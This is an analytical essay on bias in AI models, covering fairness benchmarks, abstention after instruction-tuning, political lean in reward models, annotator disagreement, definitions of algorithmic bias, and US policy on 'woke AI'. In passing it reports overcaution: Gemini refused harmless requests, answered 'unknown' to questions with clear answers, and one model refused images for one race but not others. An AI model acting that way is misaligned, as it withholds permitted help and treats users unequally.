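Another method is to fine-tune the model on the answers that raters prefer. This can teach the model not to insult a group or make false claims about it. It can also teach the model a political opinion, since the procedure is the same whatever the raters prefer.

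Developers can also train a model to abstain by rewarding it for answering "unknown" when a question gives too little information. That is the right answer when a story about two strangers gives no clue which of them stole a phone. The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. This needs no training, but it leaves the model to work out what counts as a stereotype.

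Some researchers have instead tried to edit associations out of a model's internal representation of words. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) doubt that this can fully succeed, citing a finding that the best-known method mostly hid gender bias without removing it.

### Why an opinion needs a target

Suppose f(x, a) is the score that a model gives to application x under the name a, and f(x, b) is its score for the same application under the name b. To teach the model to ignore names, a developer can penalise it during training by

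(f(x, a) − f(x, b))².

The penalty is zero whenever the two scores match, whether both applicants get 4 or both get 9. So the developer can remove the effect of the name without deciding how good the application is.

Now suppose that a model supports rent control in 70 percent of its answers and somebody calls this a bias. There is no second applicant to compare with the first. The developer would have to use a penalty like (0.7 − t)², where t is the share of answers that ought to support rent control. Training can move the figure, since Feng and colleagues shifted a model's politics by training it on partisan text, but somebody has to choose t. It could be one half, the share of voters who support rent control, or the share of economists who do, and each choice will please some people more than others.

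Swapping the proposition instead of a name still commits the developer to a target. Suppose the developer requires the model to agree equally often that a city should have rent control and that it should not. A consistent model that supports rent control in a share p of its answers will oppose it in the other 1 − p, and these are equal only if p = 0.5. The target is therefore perfect indecision, which may be defensible for rent control, but hardly for the claim that one race is superior to another.

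A developer can also aim for a model that helps equally well with essays on both sides, as Anthropic does, or one that gives no opinion. These are probably better policies for a product that people of all parties use. But someone who thinks that abortion, or banning it, is a grave wrong can object to a model that treats the question as open. Only people who want surnames to count would have a comparable objection to a model that ignores them.

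### When treating groups alike is the mistake

In February 2024 Google's Gemini app became the best-known example of over-correction. Its new image generator drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis for users who had not asked for them (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *FACT-OR-FAIR*). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google stopped the app from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

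Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. So Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for prompts where a range would clearly be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

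Many critics saw the images as political. People do disagree about how much variety a picture of football players should have, and Google had taken a position on that. But the images of Nazis were wrong by a standard both sides accept, because they misrepresented what German soldiers looked like. Google could correct them without changing its position on pictures of football players.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) treat the Gemini images as a symptom of a wider problem. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike. A model that applies this rule too broadly makes mistakes. Claude, for example, stated that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

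Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts. For instance, a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but American law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. For example, a model may have to judge which of two insulting assumptions would do more harm. Wang and colleagues left out a third kind of test, in which a model completes a sentence like "The woman worked as", because the prompt doesn't indicate whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

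The first of two scores, difference awareness, is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group. The second, contextual awareness, is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions in the second 1,000 where the model distinguished between groups but shouldn't have. In the invented example below, a developer adds an instruction to be unbiased.

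| | Right group | Wrong group | "No difference" | Needless distinctions in the second 1,000 | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 600 / 1,000 = 0.60 | 600 / 800 = 0.75 |
| After | 300 | 50 | 650 | 60 | 300 / 1,000 = 0.30 | 300 / 360 ≈ 0.83 |

An older benchmark made up only of questions like the second 1,000 would show an improvement from 80 to 94 percent. It would leave out the 300 questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong.

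Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older benchmarks, with nearly perfect scores, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The researchers then gave three of the larger models four debiasing instructions from earlier research, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instructions made models more likely to grant asylum to one group instead of refusing both.

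Instructions to notice more differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. We should expect this if a model needs to learn when a difference matters, because a general instruction to notice more or fewer differences can't teach that.

A low score on the normative benchmarks may reflect a disagreement rather than a mistake, unlike a low score on a descriptive benchmark such as the one on employment law. One set of normative questions is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit people from a certain group into an occupation. On half of them, answering that neither group needs extra effort counts as wrong. This is the old dispute over affirmative action, and someone who thinks employers should ignore race will give that answer on principle. Wang and colleagues accept that people may contest these values, and they let users choose which benchmarks to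 apply.

The debiasing instructions had a much larger effect on the normative benchmarks than on the descriptive ones. Asking a model to be unbiased pushed it towards the view that groups should get the same treatment, which is one side's position on affirmative action. A developer who added the instruction to avoid taking sides would have favoured that side without meaning to.

### Facts about groups and guesses about people

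Huang and colleagues try to separate questions where a model should report a difference between groups from questions where it should ignore one. They collected 19 American statistics, including rates of poverty, crime, voting and diabetes. Their "objective" questions ask which race or sex has the highest or lowest rate, and the model should give the true answer. Their "subjective" questions concern individuals, and the model should favour no group. For example, a supermarket guard might have to judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent theft, knowing only their names, ages, sexes and races.

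To make the second kind harder, the researchers added prompts based on three common errors in human reasoning. Some prompts gave the group statistic, which people can be tempted to apply to every member. Others described a news report about one person from a group, and others told the model to assume it was of a particular race and sex.

Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy and even treatment conflict. Suppose that each question has k possible answers and that a model gives the statistically correct one in a share a of cases. They measure how evenly its answers are spread by their entropy, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even and 0 means always the same. The spread can then be at most

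g(a) = −((1 − a) / log k) × log((1 − a) / (k − 1)) − a × (log a / log k).

With four racial groups, a model that is always right has a spread of 0, and one that is right 70 percent of the time has a spread of at most 0.68. The spread can reach 1 only if the model is right a quarter of the time, the same as guessing at random.

The conflict is less serious than it sounds, because the proof concerns accuracy and spread on the same set of questions. A model that distinguishes between kinds of question can be perfectly accurate about crime rates and perfectly even about the four shoppers. The trade-off applies when a developer uses one policy for everything, as Google in effect did. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (Huang, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the six language models and four image generators tested differed in how far they sacrificed accuracy for evenness,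 or the reverse. GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 did notably well.

An even spread is a strange ideal for the guard, though. If the model names a different shopper each time, no group does worse over many trials, but the model still singles somebody out for no reason every time. It would be better to answer that the descriptions give no evidence. A model also gets a perfect fairness score if it answers "male" both when asked who is most likely to steal and when asked who is least likely, because the two answers cancel out even though they contradict each other.

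A developer who sorts every question into facts to report and stereotypes to avoid will misclassify questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal. Census Bureau data can't answer that question, and a model that said "yes" and "no" equally often would be answering at random.

### Silence in place of an answer

When developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, its scores on stereotype tests usually improve. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) examines how this happens. The researchers gave more than a million prompts to 30 models from four families and, where possible, compared assistants with the pre-trained models they were built from. They used the standard stereotype benchmark, which offers "unknown" as an answer, and a second that offers only two people to choose between.

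Instruction-tuning mainly taught the models to answer "unknown" to questions that didn't give enough information. Two Gemma models switched to "unknown" on more than half of the questions where they had previously picked a person. But when "unknown" was removed as an option, stereotyped preferences came back, especially in smaller models. Jeong and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations layer by layer before and after tuning, and found similarities above 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. They conclude that tuning suppresses stereotypes without removing them.

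This is plausible and fits what Apsel and Jones found about reasoning, but the evidence has some gaps. The similarity measure covers everything a model represents, so removing one association might barely affect it. People who must guess about a stranger may also fall back on a stereotype they would never act on if they could decline to guess. Röttger and colleagues made a similar complaint about forcing models to choose answers on the Political Compass.

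Abstaining can make the remaining answers more stereotyped. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions that don't give enough information to answer, and it chooses the stereotyped person 55 times and the other person 45 times. The benchmark's bias score for answers that pick someone is 2 × 55/100 − 1 = 0.10. After tuning, the model answers "unknown" for 20 of the stereotyped choices and 30 of the others, which leaves 35 and 15. The score is now 2 × 35/50 − 1 = 0.40. Because "unknown" is the correct answer and the model now gives it half the time, the benchmark halves this to 0.20, which is still twice the original score. Something similar happened to the small model Llama 3.2 3B, whose average score rose from about 12 to 16 on a scale that runs to 100.

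Jeong and colleagues distinguish correct from mistaken uses of the answer "unknown". If a question asks who stole a phone and the text doesn't identify the thief, "unknown" is the right answer. A model that gives the same answer when the text does identify the thief has either misread it or put caution ahead of accuracy. Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 abstained so often that on questions with a clear answer they did about as badly as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

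The researchers match remedies to causes. If a skew persists through every stage of training, they recommend using swapped examples or other methods to change what the model has learned. If a model abstains more but leans as much as before, its developers should recalibrate its refusals. If the skew appears only under forced choice, the model needs to get better at using context.

None of these remedies fits a political opinion. "Unknown" is correct for the stolen phone because the story lacks a fact that would settle the matter. More facts may never settle a question about abortion. A company may have good reasons for keeping its model quiet on abortion, but it can't claim that silence is correct in the way "unknown" is for the phone.

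### Can a developer train only for truth?

A developer who wants to stay out of politics might reward a model simply for telling the truth. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried this with reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training. Reward models normally learn from raters' rankings, but the researchers trained these on pairs of true and false statements. The statements came from science questions, Wikipedia facts, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and a list of obvious facts that other models had generated. The researchers removed the few political items they found.

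They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in eleven of the twelve combinations of four sets of facts and three model sizes, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

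The details aren't explained very well by the left being right more often, or by slanted sets of facts. The models preferred left-leaning statements most strongly on labour unions, even more than on climate change, though science questions are more relevant to the climate than to unions. To check whether the models were reacting to style, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple program that only counts short sequences of words. Its results resembled those of the larger models for the generated facts but not for the other three sets. The cause remains unexplained. The models may have picked up political associations in pre-training. Ceron and colleagues later found that training texts skew left, which makes this more likely.

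These were small models by current standards, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so one side's statements may have sounded more factual. But the result illustrates a problem for any developer who wants to eliminate such a gap through training. Removing a climate statement's advantage makes the model less truthful if the statement scores higher because it is true, but there is no loss of accuracy in doing the same to a pro-union statement that scores higher because of some accident of the training text. The average gap combines both cases, so the developer would have to sort the statements into claims of fact and judgements of value.

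### When raters disagree

Models learn people's judgements largely from data in which raters decide which answers are better or which posts are offensive. When raters disagree, researchers often call it "annotator bias". *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) states in a footnote that it uses "bias" both for simple variation in ratings and for harms such as wrongly marking African American English as toxic, so the same word covers differences of opinion and prejudice.

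Sap and colleagues had 641 Americans rate fifteen posts. Five contained swearing but no hostility, five were in African American English, and five were anti-Black. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each. The raters also answered questions about their politics and other attitudes.

Raters disagreed in different ways about the three sorts of post. People with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). They were applying a standard of manners, one they would presumably apply to anyone who swears. Conservative raters in the second study gave posts in African American English higher scores for offensiveness and racism. Some of those posts contained slurs or swearing, which complicates the comparison, but a rater who objects to the dialect itself is reacting to who seems to be writing.

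The anti-Black posts are harder to interpret. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call these posts racist, with a correlation of −0.57. But the scale's items, which come from the Modern Racism Scale, partly measure whether someone denies that racial inequality exists. One of the posts asks why there is no white history month. Someone who denies racial inequality will find that post less objectionable, so the correlation may partly come from measuring the same opinion twice, as critics said of symbolic racism. Another post states a dislike of black doctors, which isn't harmless whatever the rater believes about inequality.

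A swap test would help here too. Researchers could show raters the same message in African American English and in standard English, keeping any swearing in both versions. A rater who objects only to the first is reacting to the dialect, while a rater who dislikes swearing will object to both if they contain it.

Developers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote. If four of six raters call a post harmless, it gets the same label as a post that all six call harmless. Sap and colleagues recommend modelling the spread of ratings and reporting who the raters were. They also compared the raters' scores with those of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter. On anti-Black posts, the filter's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of raters who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of raters who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical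 significance, so it only weakly suggests that the filter reflects one group's judgement more than the other's.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that suppressing relevant disagreement without justification during a system's development makes the system less accurate and less fair. They call this "perspectival homogenization." People from different backgrounds know different things, and groups that expect to disagree share information more thoroughly. Disagreement also gives each side a reason to look for evidence and to check the other side's. Disagreement among raters is also evidence that should make a developer less confident in a system trained on their labels.

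Fazelpour and Fleisher also draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people who have reflected together on a form of oppression, and resisted it, can often recognise it better than others can. This standpoint takes work to achieve, and belonging to the group does not guarantee it. Adding more raters from a minority may therefore help little if none of them has thought much about hate speech. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community organisations instead. Standpoint theory is controversial, but they point out that a weaker claim, that people in different situations have different evidence, supports much the same conclusion.

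On their view, disagreement is important for factual tasks as well as matters of taste, particularly when the task is complex or uncertain. Suppose one evaluator notices a privacy risk in a model's answer because she knows of another dataset that someone could combine with it. A majority vote would discard her warning as an outlier. If the evaluators had to give reasons and could respond to each other, the others might learn that she was right.

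Fazelpour and Fleisher don't want to preserve every minority view. They would give less weight to a judgement that rests on a fallacy, and more to a conclusion that several people reached independently. They think a system should give users a balanced account of a dispute if the competing views are equally justified. If there is a justified consensus, each view should get space in proportion to its support, because equal space would exaggerate the support for outlying views.

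This is a better guide than counting votes, but much of the difficulty now lies in deciding what counts as "justified". People who disagree about abortion also tend to disagree about which arguments about it are good. Fazelpour and Fleisher are mainly concerned with marginalised groups, but their proposal applies more widely. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 59 percent of the people were liberal and 29 percent conservative. A majority vote in a pool like that could discard a conservative's good objection as easily as anyone else's.

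### Discrimination defended as a viewpoint

A developer who tries to preserve disagreement among raters may also preserve judgements that aren't worth keeping. Suppose that two of six raters mark a harmless post as offensive because it is in African American English. Under a majority vote, the post would be labelled inoffensive. A system that keeps the spread of ratings might instead learn that the post has a one-in-three chance of being offensive, and a platform that hides everything above 30% would hide it. If all six raters accept the same message in standard English, the post was hidden because of its dialect.

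The raters might say they care about correct English. Asking them for reasons, as Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend, would then be useful, because they would have to explain why a grammatical habit makes a friendly message offensive. Someone screening for abuse has no reason to care about standard grammar, though a teacher marking an essay might.

Another common defence of a biased model is that it only reflects the world. Deery and Bailey, whose four imaginary lands Yun and colleagues borrowed, take this defence seriously. They imagine a camera called the iBlur that blurs anything morally objectionable. If it filmed a robbery, it would hide the robber's face from the police. Live captions of a politician's speech have to include his sexist remarks, because otherwise people who rely on the captions couldn't hold him to account. But a chatbot asked how obedient a wife should be shouldn't repeat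 a sexist answer merely because many people have written one.

The dilemma arises when a model gives morally objectionable answers because it is accurate. If developers debias it, they may remove information that people need to recognise an injustice, but if they leave it alone, it may spread the injustice further. Deery and Bailey describe how a model can learn a prejudice from the people who expressed it in its training text, then repeat it to many more people, some of whom go on to write text that later models learn from.

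Deery and Bailey discuss image searches for "CEO" as a possible example. In 2018 women ran 5 percent of the 500 largest American companies, and Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. That may weaken a stereotype, but it could also make users think women had already caught up. Deery and Bailey don't conclude that Google was wrong. They also doubt that the original results were accurate, and if they weren't, Google didn't have to choose between accuracy and weakening the stereotype.

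The defence that a model reflects the world therefore has to be checked against the facts. Deery and Bailey cite Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who object that large language models learn from text in which marginalised people are underrepresented, so the models don't reflect how people in general use language. Some biased outputs are also mistakes. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and when Deery and Bailey had Google Translate turn a Turkish passage about John's brother into English, it produced "She is a nurse." The program followed a stereotype even though the previous sentence indicated that the nurse was a man, and correcting the error would not have made the translation less accurate.

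An accurate model may be fit for one purpose and not another. The hiring program that learned from postcodes predicted fairly well whom the firm's prejudiced recruiters would hire. An investigator could use its predictions as evidence against the recruiters. If the firm used them to choose its next employees, it would continue the discrimination, and the accuracy of the predictions would not justify doing so.

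For this reason Deery and Bailey usually prefer to correct a system's outputs for each use and leave the underlying model alone. They compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, which prevents the panel's prejudices from affecting the result but doesn't remove them. This is sensible when a developer knows how people will use the system. But Jeong and colleagues' results suggest a risk, since a stereotype suppressed in one format can reappear in another, and a general-purpose model has no single use to correct for.

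Developers face the same dilemma with political opinions, but there they can't appeal to accuracy to resolve it. A model may repeat its view of abortion to millions of people, which could matter even if the view is reasonable, but a replacement view would reach just as many. Whether or not developers change the view, they also have to check how the model treats people who disagree with it, since even a reasonable view of abortion doesn't justify rating an accountant lower for rejecting it.

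## Who may call a model biased when the standard is disputed?

Regulators, campaigners and customers tell developers that a model is biased and has to change, and some can punish companies that ignore them. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that such accusations are often wrong to make, even when the accuser has a respectable view of what justice requires.

The paper opens with the case of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The algorithm approves fewer members of an ethnic minority, group B, than members of the majority, which adds to the wealth gap between them. The difference in approvals disappears among applicants with similar incomes, assets, education and credit histories. Members of B do worse on these measures, and are therefore less likely to repay, because they have faced discrimination at school, at work and in housing. One person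 will say the algorithm is unbiased because it estimates the risk correctly, while another will call it biased because it disadvantages people again for an injustice they have already suffered.

### The case for holding back

Calling an algorithm biased usually amounts to a moral demand. Someone could use "biased" in a purely descriptive way, for any algorithm that predicts better for one group than for another. But people who hear that a bank's algorithm is biased will conclude that the bank ought to fix it, stop using it or compensate the applicants it turned down. The paper advises against trying to make the word purely descriptive, since people would keep confusing the two senses and the norm against discrimination might weaken.

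The paper's second premise is that we may back a demand with power only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. If someone disagrees because of a mistake, the demand only reminds them of reasons they would accept if they thought more clearly. If their disagreement is reasonable, we are imposing our will on them, which the paper calls authoritarian. It defines power broadly, to include laws, professional guidelines, activism, social media pile-ons and haranguing a chief executive in a restaurant. It excludes philosophy seminars and a chief executive's decision that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use.

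The third premise is that the usual definitions of algorithmic bias depend on views about justice that people can reasonably reject. Under one definition from health care, for instance, an algorithm is biased if it "compounds existing inequities" between groups. Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, will accept this definition. But their view implies that making the better-off worse off is in one way good, even if nobody gains. The paper doesn't treat this objection as decisive, but argues that it leaves room for rival views. Prioritarians care most about improving the lives of the worst-off, sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and libertarians object to a distribution only if it came about through force, theft or deception.

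These definitions also assume that anyone who adds to an unjust inequality does something wrong. The paper's counterexample is Taylor Swift, who benefits from prejudices about race, looks and sexuality, and whose ticket sales widen the resulting inequalities. Perhaps the government should tax her more, but it would be odd to conclude that it is wrong for her to sell tickets. Similarly, parents who move a child from an underfunded state school to a private one may leave the state school worse off without doing anything wrong.

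If all these premises hold, it is wrong for a regulator or campaigner to impose an egalitarian definition of bias on the bank. The paper accepts that in such public disputes, the least demanding reasonable moral theory takes precedence.

### What would still count as bias

The paper proposes a definition of its own. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
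- its use violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of distributive justice; and
- nobody could reasonably deny that the violation came about in a way that involves the algorithm's users shirking their responsibilities.

In the paper's main example, trained graders detect 90 percent of serious cases of diabetic retinal damage among people who attend screening. With the help of an algorithm, they detect 97 percent of cases in ethnic group M and 100 percent in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would forbid the algorithm because it creates a gap. A prioritarian could welcome it because M does better than before, and a sufficientarian may see nothing wrong, since 97 percent is plausibly good enough. People can reasonably disagree about these standards, so nobody may impose the charge of bias. But if graders detected only 89 percent of cases in M with the algorithm, members of M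 would be worse off than without it, and all three would object. Even a libertarian could complain that the doctor had deceived patients who expected the normal standard of care.

The paper then supposes that discrimination has pushed many members of M into insecure work, where they can't afford time off for screening. As a result, M makes up at least 20 percent of diabetics but only 7.3 percent of the patients whom graders refer to specialists. With the algorithm, every 100 earlier referrals would become 7.3 × 97/90 ≈ 7.9 from M and 92.7 × 100/90 = 103.0 from everyone else. M's share would fall to 7.9/110.9 ≈ 7.1 percent, though more of its members would get treatment. The paper concludes that people can reasonably disagree about whether the hospital does anything wrong, since a diagnostic tool is hardly meant to correct discrimination in the labour market.

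Under the paper's definition, a lender's algorithm is clearly biased if it rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white one with an identical risk profile, even though some libertarians think the law should not forbid private discrimination. Those libertarians can still consider discrimination wrong and favour social pressure against it. A libertarian who thinks it isn't wrong has to argue that it neither harms nor disrespects anyone, or that such harm and disrespect don't matter.

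Some rules that never mention race are discriminatory too, such as the literacy tests that officials in the United States once used to stop Black citizens from voting. The paper argues that if it is wrong to disadvantage people deliberately in a certain way, it is also wrong to do so by accident, though perhaps not blameworthy. It applies the same reasoning to hiring tests that exclude more members of one group without measuring ability to do the job. It suggests that libertarians can object to these tests because the firm is wasting its shareholders' money. This reply seems weak because it treats the shareholders, rather than the people who failed the test, as the injured party.

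If the bank's algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, the first condition isn't met and we needn't discuss justice. But accuracy can mean several things. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) describes COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores were only slightly less predictive for Black men than for white men, yet it was much more likely to wrongly class Black defendants as likely reoffenders and white defendants as safe.

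The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose the bank considers 1,000 applicants from each group and its algorithm makes the decisions in this table.

| | Majority | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Refused by the algorithm | 200 | 600 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 120 / 200 = 60% | 360 / 600 = 60% |
| Accepted applicants who default | 80 / 800 = 10% | 40 / 400 = 10% |
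| Good borrowers refused | 80 / 800 = 10% | 240 / 600 = 40% |

A refusal is equally good evidence of risk in both groups, so the bank can say it treats them alike. But among people who would have repaid, members of B are four times as likely to be refused as members of the majority. The algorithm also makes the right decision for 84 percent of the majority and only 72 percent of B. Edenberg and Wood cite proofs that an algorithm often can't satisfy several such measures at once. People who disagree about justice will probably disagree about which measure matters, and therefore about whether the algorithm meets even the first condition of a definition meant to avoid such disputes.

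### Does bias need a theory of justice?

Edenberg and Wood draw nearly the opposite lesson from the confusion over "bias". They start from Rawls's claim that justice is the first virtue of social institutions. Algorithms help to decide who gets credit, housing, work and prison time, so we should ask whether the resulting institutions are just, and a measure of bias can't answer that. Rawls proposed asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to belong to group B could well reject a rule that lets banks pass on the effects of old discrimination. (Rawls is thus useful to both sides, since he also gave the standard explanation of why reasonable people disagree.)

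Edenberg and Wood are also wary of attempts to separate the senses of "bias". They think such work helps with clear cases of harm, but warn that it can neutralise the word, undermine public calls for justice and help companies to avoid accountability. The bank, for example, could answer every complaint by saying that its critics merely hold a different theory of justice. They also think the alternative, designing for justice, is difficult because it may end in debates much like those about fairness measures.

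They are right that we can't determine which gaps are wrong without some view about what people owe each other. Wrongful bias therefore can't be defined by statistics alone, but the distinction between bias and disagreement never depended on such a definition and still holds. We can call the penalty on a Black-coded name a bias because people with very different theories of justice agree that the name should not count. In the bank's case they don't agree, so a critic has to argue for her view of justice as well as point to the gap.

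The warning about accountability is more troubling, because companies have an obvious interest in describing complaints as differences of opinion. But a bank that calls a complaint a disagreement still has to explain why a past wrong should lower someone's chance of a loan, which may be harder than publishing a reassuring statistic.

### Who draws the line?

Someone has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and that decision can itself be political. In the 1950s, many educated white Americans thought decent people could disagree about segregation. A regulator who accepted this would have put complaints about segregation in the same category as complaints about tax rates. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* has a version of this problem, because most of its conclusions depend on treating classical liberal or libertarian views as reasonable. It concedes that its definition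 would become more egalitarian if someone showed that those views were unreasonable.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to draw the line from outside politics. But a critic who thinks the segregationists drew it in the wrong place must believe there was a better place. If the line were only an expression of power, she could dislike where they drew it, but she couldn't say they were mistaken. So the objection makes the distinction harder to apply, especially for officials, but doesn't show that it is empty.

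The objection that prejudice can produce what looks like principle also assumes that the two differ. Someone might support a literacy test out of a sincere belief that voters should be able to read about the candidates. We call the historical tests a pretext because officials used them to keep Black citizens from voting, and this criticism makes sense only if acting on a sincere belief would have been different. Investigators may be unable to tell prejudice from principle in a single decision, as with the grader who gave housing supply a high weight because he disliked a group whose members mostly rent.

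The objection that neutrality favours existing arrangements is more serious, though mainly for the public-justification argument. If we adopt the least demanding theory, the bank may carry on while its critics look for reasons that every reasonable person would accept. But a member of B may also have reasonable objections to the bank's rule, and the bank can turn her down without satisfying them. A defender could reply that the bank isn't ordering anyone to do anything when it refuses a loan. This reply is fairly persuasive for one small bank, but less so if every bank uses the same algorithm, because she then has to live by its standard whether she accepts it or not.

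The requirement may also fail its own test. An egalitarian might think carefully about the argument and still believe that campaigners may demand what justice requires, even if some reasonable libertarians disagree. If her view is reasonable, then by the paper's own standard nobody may use power to back a demand that she stop campaigning. The authors set a high bar for reasonable disagreement, so they could reply that her view doesn't meet it, but they would have to show what mistake she has made or what evidence she lacks. So at a minimum, they need to explain why doing nothing should be the default.

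The egalitarian's dispute with the bank may still be a principled disagreement, but recognising it as one doesn't tell us who should give way. Someone can accept that the bank's managers are reasonable and still vote for a law that makes them change their algorithm.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order that put these arguments to a practical test. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, it must not take a party's side or slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

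The order's definition of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) covers several different things. It includes "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", an error that people of any party can object to, and "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", which is unequal treatment. It also includes the use of "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". These are contested ideas, some of them academic theories and others claims about how people or institutions behave. People can examine the evidence for a claim about systemic racism in mortgage lending, for example, and a model that summarised good evidence for it would not be distorting anything.

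The order's examples are just as mixed, though it describes them all as products of the same ideology. One image generator got history wrong by changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Another model refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. It fails a swap test, and the user who was refused has the same sort of complaint as the applicant with the wrong surname. In the last example, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. This is a moral judgement, but the model did not misreport a fact or treat one user worse than another.

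The principles are also in some tension. Suppose an official asks why lenders reject more Black applicants than white ones. A truthful answer would mention differences in income and credit history, and any evidence of discrimination, conscious or not. A cautious company might train its model to leave out the last part, in case "unconscious bias" counts as dogma. The company would then be putting its guess about what the second principle requires ahead of the first principle.

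The order is a mild use of power by the standard of the public-justification argument. An agency choosing software for its own staff is like a chief executive choosing it for her company, and the order itself urges hesitation about regulating models in the private market. Its second principle also permits partisan judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. Companies may comply by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, which is sensible because a government can require openness without first deciding where the political centre is. But the order singles out ideas associated with the left as its example of dogma, so a reasonable person on the left can't be expected to accept it as a neutral description of neutrality. A company that breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem in time must also pay for its model's removal.

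In December 2025 the director of the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), with instructions for agencies on carrying out the order. The memo repeats the two principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI", so the second, as written, now applies to dogmas of any kind. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

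At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask about training, filters, standing instructions and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, similar to those developers already use to measure even-handedness. Paired prompts can show that a model serves one side better than the other, which is a fairer basis for a contract than the model's position on a questionnaire.

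However, the memo contains no definition of dogma and no pass mark. Reports from users will also be hard to interpret. If Kelly is right about how people attribute bias, officials will mostly report answers they disagree with. An agency staffed largely by one party's supporters could collect a long list of complaints about a model that treats everybody alike. The agency would need to check whether the model gives an equivalent answer when the politics of the request are reversed.

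### Colorado and "false results"

The federal dispute with Colorado is about discrimination against people, where bias ought to be easier to distinguish from disagreement. In 2024 the state passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions or are a substantial factor in them. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that developers and the companies using their systems had to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Companies using the systems also had to adopt a risk management policy and assess the systems' impact.

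Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025) cites this law as an example of states requiring companies to "embed ideological bias within models". It warns that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs.

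Whether preventing discrimination would make a model's results false depends on what the model is predicting. If a regulator required the bank to give members of B the same average score as everyone else, some scores would overstate the chance of repayment. The order has a point there. But the hiring program that learned from postcodes predicted whom prejudiced recruiters would hire. Correcting it would make those predictions less accurate without making it worse at finding people who can do the job. And when a model gives a harsher verdict on a defendant whose statement is in African American English, it is hard to see what truth the verdict contains.

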